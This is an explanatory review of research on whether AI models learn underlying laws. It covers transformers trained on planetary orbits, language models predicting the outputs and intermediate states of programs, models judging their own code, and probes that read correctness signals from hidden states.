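Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to see whether it would learn something like Newton's law by learning to predict orbits.

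Its predictions were excellent. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planets stay still. It did much worse on the inductive bias probe. The researchers fine-tuned the model on small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the Newtonian state, which consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

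They also fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. To summarise what it had learned, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. For one sample of the model's predictions, with m₁ as the planet's mass and m₂ as the sun's, the search returned:

F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂)

For another sample, symbolic regression returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance has no effect, whereas under Newton's law doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. As a check, the researchers gave the true state to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression on that method's predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

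Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five samples, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. They conclude that the model behaves as if it used a different law for each galaxy. That seems too strong, because each galaxy was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and fitting elaborate formulas to noisy predictions would also produce a different formula each time. It is safer to conclude that no simple law describes the predictions.

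A sun that is much heavier than its planets barely moves, which may have made gravity hard to learn from the training data. The researchers therefore trained another model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. The formula became F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is simpler but still wrong.

### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

The testing method may also be at fault. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026). They first left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a linear probe on its hidden states. On solar systems outside the training range, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so the network's own processing supplied much of the information. After they fine-tuned the whole network to predict the force, the correlation fell to 0.05.

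Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's representations of speed and distance. They blame narrow data, because every sun in their copy of the fine-tuning dataset had the same mass. This is a plausible explanation for the part of the original study that used only our solar system. It is less convincing for the force formulas, which Vafa and colleagues obtained after fine-tuning on 9,000 systems with suns of many masses.

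Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks on simulated supernovae, which none of the networks had learned to predict well. Probes found almost no trace of the explosion's internal energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned about energy during fine-tuning.

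The disagreement is partly about what to measure. A probe on an unchanged network tests whether the network contains information about force, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the model relies on that information when learning something new. For a laboratory adapting an orbit model to a new problem, a failure after fine-tuning matters whether the physics was missing from the start or fine-tuning erased it. But the failure alone is not good evidence that the original model never represented force.

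### Getting a transformer to compute forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the training and got transformers to represent gravitational force almost exactly. They first identified a problem with the original model's input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of the bins' positions explained 86% of their variation, which makes it hard to calculate the distance r, let alone 1/r².

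Liu and colleagues therefore gave their models ordinary numerical coordinates. This alone worked badly because small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training made the model more robust to its own errors.

The last change was to let the model see only the two most recent positions. In Newtonian mechanics that is enough. For a short time step Δt, the planet's next position is approximately

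r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r(t) is now the planet's position relative to the sun and a(t) is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, so the only thing left to work out is the effect of gravity. With this restriction, a linear probe explained about 99.9% of the variation in the force.

When the model could use 100 positions, the figure for force dropped to about 90%, but probes could read off the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. In effect, the model was fitting an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. It also predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise. Training a model to predict accurately can therefore favour fitting ellipses over calculating forces. An ellipse fitted to past positions would give wrong predictions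 if something knocked the planet into a new orbit, much as experience of shortest routes is little help after a detour. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models will do better in unfamiliar situations.

Their setup was simpler than the original. The sun's pull had the same strength in every example, so the model didn't have to learn how force depends on mass. The researchers also chose to show it two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, an advantage nobody has when looking for an unknown law. The result refutes the idea that transformers can't learn to compute forces, although Vafa and colleagues had not claimed this. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa said they were asking whether models had so far made the leap from predictions to world models, not whether they could.

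### Large language models and unfamiliar laws

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a newsletter article about the experiment, argues that the largest language models have roughly 10,000 times as many parameters as the orbit transformer and might succeed where it failed. Vafa and colleagues had included a small test of three large models from mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor.

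However, the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. A model could understand gravity well and still not apply the inverse-square law to a column labelled "Outcome". Newer models have also replaced all three, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

In more recent tests, language models have to find a law and state it. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), they write the laws of simulated worlds as Python programs, which the benchmark then fits to data. For a two-dimensional world with gravity, one model's answer was an attraction proportional to 1/r instead of the familiar 1/r², with the explanation that this is the natural form of the law in two dimensions. Unlike the orbit transformer, this model could use physics learned from text. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) changes one physical law in each of 14 simulated scenes, which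 makes textbook knowledge less reliable, and keeps ordinary physics in a fifteenth as a control.

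## Predicting what a program does without running it

Programming languages have exact, public rules that an interpreter applies perfectly, so researchers can run a program to check any prediction about what it will do. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of such predictions, built from 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines each. In output prediction, the model gets a function and an input and has to state the result. In input prediction, it gets the function and a result and has to find an input that produces that result.

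The functions had to be ordinary but unfamiliar. Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, wrote 102,000 of them around standard operations on strings, lists and dictionaries, and the interpreter supplied the correct outputs. The researchers removed any that needed heavy arithmetic or a lot of memory, and drew 800 at random from the rest. A good programmer should be able to solve each in about a minute. One of them, slightly shortened, runs:

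```python
def f(s):
    t = s.rstrip("a")
    return t.rstrip("e")
```

The method `rstrip` removes all consecutive copies of a given letter from the end of a string. With the input "xxxxaaee", the first line, which strips a's, removes nothing because the string ends in e. The second line strips both e's and leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4, the best model in the study, answered "xxxx", as if the two lines ran in the opposite order. But when asked for an input that produces "xxxxaa", it correctly gave "xxxxaae".

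A model can write good code without being good at predicting what code does. WizardCoder 34B is Code Llama 34B with further training on data from OpenAI's models. This training raised the model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing code, from 53.7% to 73.2%, but WizardCoder did not predict outputs significantly better than Code Llama. Phi-1, a small model, beat most of the larger ones on HumanEval and came near the bottom on CRUXEval, which tests prediction. Among models without this kind of training, the two scores tended to rise together, so the skills are related. But a high score for writing code is poor evidence that a model can predict what code does, particularly if developers have optimised for the writing test.

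GPT-4 correctly predicted the outputs of 63% of short functions when it answered immediately and about 82% when it first reasoned step by step. By September 2025 the open model CWM scored 94.3%, so functions this short are now too easy to distinguish strong models.

### Four questions about each program

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, extended the test to longer runs and to the values a program holds partway through. They built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most of the programs are solutions to hard programming-contest problems, 30 are textbook algorithms, and one is a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The models could not use tools or run any code.

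One contest program reads a string S of 0s and 1s. Condensed and with clearer variable names, its main loop is:

```python
zeros, ones, total = 0, 0, 0
for bit in S:
    if bit == "1":
        new_zeros, new_ones = ones, zeros + 1
    else:
        new_zeros, new_ones = 1, zeros + ones
    total += new_ones
    zeros, ones = new_zeros, new_ones
print(total)
```

NAND is an operation that combines two bits and gives 0 only if both are 1. The program takes every stretch of consecutive characters in S, combines the characters from left to right with NAND, and counts the stretches that give 1. The model has to answer four questions about it, each in a fresh session:

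| Question | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, short run | 00110 | 9 |
| Final output, long run | 01 repeated 501 times | 251502 |
| State inside the loop, after 501 steps | same long input | total = 63250, ones = 500, new_ones = 500 |
| State just after the loop | same long input | total = 251502, ones = 2, new_ones = 2 |

The long input has 1,002 characters, so the loop runs 1,002 times. A model could work through every step, but it doesn't have to. With this input, a 0 at position k adds k − 1 to `total`, and every 1 adds 2. The final output is therefore

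(0 + 2 + 4 + … + 1000) + 501 × 2 = 250,500 + 1,002 = 251,502

Someone who spots this pattern can predict the result with a few lines of arithmetic. As Chen and colleagues point out, a model may simulate the updates, derive a formula or recognise a familiar algorithm, and its accuracy doesn't show which it did.

They tested four models, three of them both with and without reasoning. These are the percentages of completed responses that were correct:

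| Model | Reasoning | Short run | Long run | Inside loop | After loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
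| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Models scored much higher with reasoning. Averaged over the four questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% with reasoning and 25.2% at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI offers. The other two models tested both ways gained 33 and 55 points. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the best current models may score higher than the top row.

Models score lower on intermediate states partly because of the form of the question. In the NAND example, the state after the loop includes the final output and two other numbers, and one wrong number makes the whole answer wrong. The code for these questions also has extra lines that count iterations and stop the program, so the model has more to follow. If a model scores 77.0% on final outputs and 63.5% on states, the gap therefore doesn't show that it often gets the output right without knowing the state.

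### Why longer runs are harder

Comparing the short and long runs of the same code is cleaner, because only the input changes. Across 2,397 such pairs in Python, switching to the longer run turned 528 correct answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into correct ones. With reasoning on, the counts were 339 and 26.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless don't attribute the errors to the number of steps alone. A different input can also send the program down different branches, make the arithmetic harder and lengthen the answer, which grows from one digit to six in the NAND example. After adjusting for the model, the type of question and the amount of data the program held, they estimated that doubling the number of steps raised the odds of an error by 5%, with a 95% interval from −1% to 11%. However, adjusting for the type of question means that this analysis mostly compares long runs with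 other long runs, so it can't rule out that most of the increase in errors occurs between five steps and a thousand.

The models got almost every question about the NetworkX routine wrong. The routine finds the lowest-cost way to send a flow through a network, and the researchers ran it on 30 different networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, none of them about intermediate states, and the other six settings answered none correctly. Strict marking doesn't explain the low scores, since ignoring stray spaces would have added only five correct answers across all the models. But one routine can't represent library code in general, and when nearly every answer is wrong, it is hard to tell from the errors what made the task difficult.

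Models also scored low on a broader test of large projects. For *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) wrote 480 questions about tests in 12 Python projects. Models could browse the source files but not run them, and the median question involved a run of nearly 4,000 lines. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 37.7% correctly. It scored 81% on whether a property holds throughout a set of tests, where guessing can help, and 48% on the values of variables in a single test. It scored 7% on data flow, which means working out where each value the program used was assigned. In one data-flow question, it listed 260 links when the run contained 44, because it followed the code into helper functions outside the scope of the question.

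In a counterfactual test, the researchers also changed the inputs to 58 questions that GPT-5.4 had answered correctly, and the model got 33 of the new versions wrong. This result overstates its weakness, because the procedure kept revising the inputs until the model failed or the attempts ran out. Two smaller models that played no part in choosing the inputs fell from 28 and 27 correct answers to 14 each on the new versions. Their results are fairer evidence that success on one input often doesn't carry over to another, although the new inputs deliberately included edge cases and may have been harder.

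### Training on recorded runs

Source code shows what a programmer wrote, but seldom what each line did when it ran. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, tried to supply the missing information. CWM has 32 billion parameters, and its training included traces of more than 120 million Python functions, along with traces of contest solutions and of tests from real projects. Each trace alternates between a line of code and the local variables, with an ellipsis for any value that hasn't changed. In this format, a trace of the faulty function `common`, with [6, 8, 1] as both lists, would contain roughly the following:

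| Line executed | Local variables afterwards |
|---|---|
| (function call) | l1 = [6, 8, 1], l2 = [6, 8, 1] |
| `shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))` | l1 = .., l2 = .., shared = [8, 1, 6] |
| `shared.sort()` | l1 = .., l2 = .., shared = [1, 6, 8] |
| `return list(set(shared))` | returns [8, 1, 6] |

The last row shows a sorted list losing its order, a change that can't be seen in the source code. A model trained on many such traces has direct evidence of how sets behave.

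CWM's score for output prediction on CRUXEval depended heavily on how it answered:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 66.6% |
| Immediate answer in the trace format | 58.1% |
| Full trace, then the answer | 87.7% |
| Reasoning in ordinary language, then the answer | 94.3% |

Even after training on those traces, CWM did only slightly better than GPT-4 when it answered immediately. Writing out a trace first helped much more. Ordinary reasoning did best, but took 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a trace.

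*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined where the traces go wrong. One test used programs in which each line reshuffles the values of five variables. CWM's accuracy fell sharply on programs of more than 64 lines, usually because it miscopied the next line and then correctly worked out the result of the wrong line. When Rahmani supplied the correct lines, CWM still got the final values right 90% of the time after 128 steps. It could work out the effect of each line but failed to track its position in the program, much as the taxi model trained on random walks had an accurate map but failed to track the taxi's location.

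CWM had a separate weakness with strings. Its accuracy fell from 75% on chains of two string operations to 25% on chains of five. It made no errors on chains of five operations on numbers, lists and other non-string data, though the test had only ten examples of each type. CWM got individual string operations right 95.3% of the time, so if errors were independent, it would have got about 79% of five-operation chains right (0.953⁵). Rahmani attributes the extra errors to how text is split into tokens. The characters "-." form a single token on their own, but that token doesn't appear among the tokens for "a-.-.b", so the model can't easily find "-." in the longer string. Such errors come from how the model receives text, so they are weak evidence about how well it understands programs.

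### Better prediction without better repairs

The CodeGen Team hoped that learning what code does would also help a model write and fix it. To test this, they trained several smaller, 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data and measured how well the models predicted programs' outputs and inputs on CRUXEval. After fine-tuning the models further, they also tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems to fix in open-source projects.

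| Added training data | Output prediction | Input prediction | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| GitHub pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agents' work | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Adding traces raised output prediction by 29.3 points but changed the repair score by only 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500. WizardCoder had shown the reverse pattern, writing better code without clearly improving at prediction. Each skill can therefore improve a lot without the other.

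There are several possible reasons the traces didn't help with repairs. On SWE-bench, a model works as an agent that can run the code, so it has less need to predict the result. The difficult part may be finding the faulty code or interpreting the bug report. Most of the traces also came from single functions, while a bug in a large project may involve many files. And a model that solves fewer than one problem in five may be too weak in other ways to benefit. The experiment doesn't show which of these reasons apply, but the last row of the table suggests that practice at the task itself mattered more. Training on recordings of agents working on real projects raised the repair score by 3.7 points and output prediction by only 0.6.

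Other studies suggest that traces do little to help models write or repair code. *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025) found that adding traces to fine-tuning data did not significantly improve code generation in three models. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) tested this more directly by showing models the actual trace of their failed program before they tried to repair it. On 175 contest problems, they solved 51.7% without a trace and 52.1% with one. The paper's explanation is that many of these programs correctly implement an algorithm that is wrong for the problem. Their traces are accurate but don't reveal the right algorithm.

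The 29-point gain in output prediction did not show up elsewhere. One would expect it to if output prediction measured a general understanding that all programming skills draw on, so this is a reason to interpret CRUXEval scores narrowly. It is much weaker evidence that knowing how code behaves is useless for repairing it, because an agent can get that knowledge by running the code in an interpreter.

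### Understanding or slow simulation?

One could see step-by-step reasoning either as the way a model understands a program or as a laborious imitation of an interpreter, which works for short programs and fails for long ones. Human programmers also make mistakes when they work through a program step by step. Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, distinguish tracing, which means finding a particular result such as f(1), from comprehension, which involves general relationships such as the value of f(x) for any x. When they briefly showed people ten variables with their values, the participants recalled about seven. People tracing programs also accidentally swapped the values of different variables.

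We would still say that these people understand programs. Tracing also seems to be part of how people come to understand them. Crichton and colleagues cite earlier findings that students who trace accurately do better on comprehension questions, and that experts trace when a program's structure is unfamiliar. Their own participants weren't allowed to use paper, but a model that writes out its reasoning has something like a notepad, so a programmer with a notepad is a fairer comparison.

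Even someone who knows every rule can get a long calculation wrong. If each step is correct with probability p and errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a model that simulated all 1,002 steps of the NAND program would finish correctly only 37% of the time. At 99.99%, it would do so 90% of the time. *DuET* (2026) gives the same explanation for why GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, could carry out pseudocode programs effectively only up to about 100 steps. Failure on a long run is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know the rules of the language.

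Further training raises accuracy, but accuracy still falls as programs get longer. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) trained a model on execution traces in which symbols stand in for unknown inputs. The trained model recognised 91.7% of faulty programs of up to 25 lines, but only 57.1% of those with 101 to 200 lines. Before this training, the figures were 80.8% and 30.4%.

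Reasoning can also do things that simulation can't. No finite run can show that a program will never stop, and nobody can try every input. The CodeGen Team tested whether models could tell if a program always stops, using 115 programs that do and 115 that don't, so giving the same answer every time would score 50%. Compared with answering immediately, reasoning raised CWM's score from 37% to 94% and Qwen3-32B's from 49% to 94%. In one example, CWM worked through several inputs and then generalised to all of them. The programs are translations of published C programs, so the models may have seen some of the originals, but that would not explain why reasoning helped so much.

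A model that reasons might still rely on what code usually means instead of following the rules. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, gave models the formal rules of a small C-like language. The models had to predict whether a program would run successfully or stop with an error and, if there was an error, which rule the program broke. In one version of the language, familiar operators swapped meanings, so `3045 * 0` was a division by zero. In another, unfamiliar symbols replaced the operators and keywords.

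With one of the two styles of rules and short programs written by people, Ministral 3 14B scored as follows:

| Language | Immediate answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal symbols | 90% | 99% |
| Swapped meanings | 75% | 79% |
| Unfamiliar symbols | 32% | 91% |

Reasoning almost tripled the score with unfamiliar symbols, where past experience of code is little help, so the model could evidently apply rules it had only just read. Reasoning barely helped with swapped meanings, where the model had to resist a habit. On much longer, randomly generated programs, the three reasoning scores fell to 88%, 54% and 66%. Marinov and colleagues conclude that models rely on what they learned in training instead of systematically applying the rules. The results for swapped operators support this, but those for unfamiliar symbols suggest that the obstacle is often habit rather than an inability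 to follow rules.

Models can also learn to predict a program's later state without writing out the states in between. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained CWM further on recordings of debugging sessions. A debugger lets a programmer pause a program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and inspect its variables. The "neural debugger" predicts what those variables would be at the breakpoint. It correctly predicted 83.2% of CRUXEval's outputs in a single jump, compared with 58.1% for the original CWM in its trace format. For that score, it was told which line the function returns on, and without that hint it scored 77.9%. Accuracy fell as the jumps got longer. The model reliably predicted which line would run next, and most of its errors were in the values of variables.

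A model that answers immediately must still calculate inside the network, which may partly explain why written steps help. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this calculation in *From Brewing into Resolution*, testing Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on short programs with single-digit answers. A probe could typically read the right answer from the hidden state before the remaining layers could use it, with an average gap of 10.7 layers, or 38% of the network's depth. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same steps written out in order, the answer became readable at about the same depth, but the two versions differed in whether it then became usable. So a model may answer wrongly even when the right answer is present in its hidden states.

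Each view of step-by-step reasoning fits part of the evidence. Models that reason can work out general facts about programs, which imitating an interpreter would not give them, but they become unreliable when they must track exact values through a long run. In a small pilot, Chen, Bucur and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct general rule for each of 12 difficult programs with long runs, such as a formula relating one step to the next. Correct answers rose only from 24 to 26 out of 36, and stayed at 24 when the model also had to explain its answer. Some of the explanations stated the rule correctly but then made mistakes in arithmetic or in copying a number. An interpreter would prevent those mistakes, but running a program on chosen inputs can't establish that it stops on every input, so a coding agent still needs general reasoning.

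## Language models judging programs they wrote

A model that reviews its own code has to judge programs that it has already assigned a high probability. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* examines what happens when those programs are wrong. It calls an incorrect program a counterfeit if a model produced it in ordinary sampling and it passed a weak check. Programs for HumanEval problems had to pass at least 10% of an enlarged set of tests, while those for problems from LeetCode, an interview-practice site, had to run without crashing or timing out.

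One counterfeit, condensed here, should return True only if the brackets in a string match:

```python
def correct_bracketing(text):
    if ")" in text:
        return False
    depth = 0
    for char in text:
        depth += 1 if char == "(" else -1
        if depth < 0:
            return False
    return depth == 0
```

The mistake is in the first check, which returns False for any string that contains a closing bracket. The last line returns False for a string of only opening brackets, so only the empty string gets True. The program still passes some tests because False is the right answer whenever the brackets don't match. When GPT-4 had to predict the output for "()", it identified the closing bracket but concluded that the function wouldn't return False yet, because the closing bracket came after the opening one. The code makes no such exception, so GPT-4 was following the function's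 intended behavior rather than the code itself.

Models also had trouble telling counterfeits from correct programs. The study used five counterfeits and five correct programs per problem, so guessing would score 50%. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 scored about 60%, mainly because they approved too many counterfeits. GPT-4 scored about 80% and wasn't biased toward approval, but it sometimes dismissed faults it had found. In one case it pointed out that a program ignored capital letters, then accepted it on the assumption that capitals didn't matter.

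Other models often made the kind of mistake GPT-4 made with the brackets, predicting a correct program's output on inputs where the counterfeit gives a wrong one. Sometimes they did this more often than they predicted the counterfeit's actual output. The prompts asking for outputs left out the problem description, so the models could infer a program's purpose only from its code, including the function names.

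In the repair test, the researchers told CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder only that a program was wrong. In most settings, the models succeeded less often at repairing the program than at writing a new one. Repair did best with DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, where it beat writing a new solution on 35 of 81 problems. A faulty program in the prompt could also lead the model to repeat the same approach, so the weak results may not be purely a failure of understanding.

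The study found no sign that models had more trouble with their own counterfeits than with those of other models. Counterfeits were also no easier for a model to detect on problems it usually solved. The difficulty therefore seems to come from the programs themselves rather than from a model's bias toward its own work.

Newer open models are still unreliable when they have to answer without reasoning first. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b for a one-word verdict on their own programs. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct programs they accepted and the share of wrong ones they rejected, ranged from 57% to 74%. They sometimes approved too many programs and sometimes too few. On one benchmark, gpt-oss accepted 45% of its programs although 80% were correct. On a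 smaller sample, letting it reason before answering raised its balanced accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%. Both models are small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest ones.

### Training a model to simulate its own code

Training can remove part of this weakness. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) started from recorded runs like those in CWM's training and had Qwen3-32B rewrite each one as an explanation in ordinary language. An explanation can say that a loop reverses a string instead of listing every step. They discarded explanations that ended with the wrong output, which left about 80 million for ordinary functions and 115,000 for contest solutions.

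Models were fine-tuned on these explanations and then trained with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model received a program and an input, reasoned through the run and predicted the output, earning a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B scored 68.0% on CRUXEval's output predictions with the explanations and 37.5% without them.

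Meta's official CWM correctly predicted 57.7% of the outputs of its own contest solutions. A version that Maimon and colleagues trained both to solve problems and to predict outputs reached 80.2%. The retrained model also wrote correct programs more often, which could explain some of the gain, because a model can predict a correct program's output just by working out what the program is meant to do.

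Solutions by another model provide a fairer test. Only 56.3% of Qwen3-32B's programs passed all the sample tests on one set of contest problems, and 72.3% did on another. A version of CWM trained only to predict outputs predicted 86.1% of these programs' outputs correctly. A model that assumed every program worked would probably have scored well below that, so this version of CWM must have followed many of the faulty programs as written.

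### Choosing and repairing programs without running them

Contest problems usually come with one to four sample tests, each an input with its correct output. Maimon and colleagues used simulation to choose among several candidate programs for the same problem. The model predicts each candidate's output on every sample input, and the candidates are ranked by

score(s) = number of sample tests on which the predicted output of program s is correct

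The model submits the candidate with the highest score and breaks ties at random. This solved 2 to 8 percentage points more problems than submitting a single solution. The sample tests were already in the prompt when the model wrote the candidates, so it evidently had not used them fully.

The researchers also built a self-repair loop:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. In a separate prompt for each sample test, it sees only the program and the input, and predicts the output.
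3. In another prompt, it compares its predictions with the correct outputs and either submits the program or writes a new one.
4. If it writes a new one, it returns to step 2, with a limit of ten solutions in total.

The separate prompts keep the correct output hidden during the simulation. During training, the model received the real outputs of its programs, and it relied on its own predictions only when tested. These are the shares of problems solved on two sets, CodeContests and LiveCodeBench:

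| Model and method | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| CWM retrained for contests, no loop | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| CWM retrained for the loop, simulated outputs | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| CWM retrained for the loop, real outputs | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| Official CWM, no loop | 49.0% | 57.4% |
| Official CWM, simulated outputs | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, no loop | 44.7% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, simulated outputs | 34.1% | 38.5% |

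Simulation gave the retrained model roughly half the benefit of real execution. On CodeContests, the loop corrected 10.4% of the model's first solutions and broke another 5.0%, raising its success rate from 57.8% to 63.2%. But the model trained without the loop achieved 60.8%, so part of the improvement only made up for weaker first attempts.

The same loop lowered the scores of both models that had not been trained to use it. Maimon and colleagues read through examples and found that these models struggled to predict outputs and ignored the feedback. A wrong prediction about a correct program can also lead a model to change the program.

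Even a model that could perfectly simulate its program on the sample tests would still miss errors those tests don't expose. With real execution, 86.1% of the final programs for CodeContests passed the sample tests, but only 65.3% also passed the hidden tests that decide whether a solution counts. Similarly, the function `common` passed every test HumanEval supplied but was still wrong.

A model may also fail to repair its program when given accurate feedback. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B up to four more attempts at each of the 266 problems it had failed, showing it the error output each time, and it solved only 20. Qwen3-4B is a small model, but the result fits the earlier finding that traces of failed programs rarely reveal the right algorithm.

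### Predicting success before a program exists

A model's hidden states may contain information about correctness that its verdict doesn't reflect. Researchers test for this with probes and usually report the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen passing program higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Di Cicco trained a probe on Qwen3-4B's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. On 444 problems, the probe predicted with an AUC of 0.881 whether the model's first attempt would pass. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, so the probe might partly have been measuring length. To check, Di Cicco used a linear fit to predict each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, then subtracted the predictions. The AUC fell only to 0.842, so length explains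 little of the result.

Yet the probe can't have assessed a program that didn't exist. It was predicting whether this model would solve this problem, and length is only one sign of a problem's difficulty. Campos and colleagues therefore also calculated the AUC using only pairs of programs written for the same problem, where difficulty can't help:

| What the probe could read | Qwen3-Coder, all pairs | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all pairs | gpt-oss, same problem |
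|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| Problem and finished code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |

For Qwen3-Coder, reading the program added almost nothing to the overall score, and the probe was only modestly better than chance at choosing between two solutions to the same problem. For gpt-oss, the hidden states held much more information about the program itself. But when Campos and colleagues trained the probe on one programming language and tested it on another, its same-problem score for gpt-oss dropped from 0.781 to 0.623. These probes therefore seem more useful for deciding which problems need careful testing than for choosing the best of several solutions.

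### Looking ahead in coding agents

Coding agents work on one program over many steps, so researchers can also probe them for signs of what they will write later. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* collected 22,714 runs in which agents tried to fix real software. After each edit, the researchers checked whether the program parsed or compiled, whether it passed all its tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether the agent had broken anything that used to work. Probes predicted whether the program would pass all its tests with an AUC of up to 0.83. On a benchmark the probes hadn't been trained on, the AUC for the two correctness properties was between 0.63 and 0.78.

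The researchers then trained probes to predict the state of the program up to 50 steps ahead. They call the distance at which this works the agent's latent programming horizon. For Laguna-XS.2, one of the two models, the AUC for predicting whether the program would pass all tests started at about 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.82 on the other. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps ahead, and was still slightly above chance at 50. The researchers interpret this as evidence that agents anticipate programs they have not yet written.

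At least part of the result could be explained without the agent planning ahead. A typical run had 52 steps but only two edits, so the program was often unchanged 25 steps later. Agents also run tests as they work, and the results stay in their context. Before the first edit, the program still has the original bug, so a probe could do well partly by detecting whether the agent has changed anything yet. A probe that detects easy problems will also predict eventual success however many steps ahead it is, which could explain why the AUC levels off above 0.5. The control, which retrained the probes on shuffled labels, doesn't rule out any of these explanations. Comparing different runs on the same problem at the same stage would better show how much the agent has planned.

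### A signal that depends on how one measures it

A general internal marker of correctness in models should work across different kinds of programs. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for one by comparing a model's hidden states for right and wrong solutions to the same tasks. They found the main direction in which the differences varied, then scored new programs by how far their hidden states pointed in that direction. In one task, the program had to sum the odd numbers at even positions in a list. CodeLlama 7B assigned a higher probability to a program that checked the odd positions than to a correct one.

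On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use Python libraries, using the direction to choose among four programs gave the right one 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. Asking the models how confident they were gave the right one at most 41% of the time. But the right program was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the other three always came from language models. Choosing the program with the highest probability was right only 5% to 6% of the time, far below the 25% expected by chance, so the reference solutions must have differed noticeably in style. The direction could also have reflected that difference. Style doesn't explain the whole result, though, because when all the candidates came from the same model, using the direction still improved on that model's usual success rate by 51.1% on average, compared with 32.5% for picking a candidate at random.

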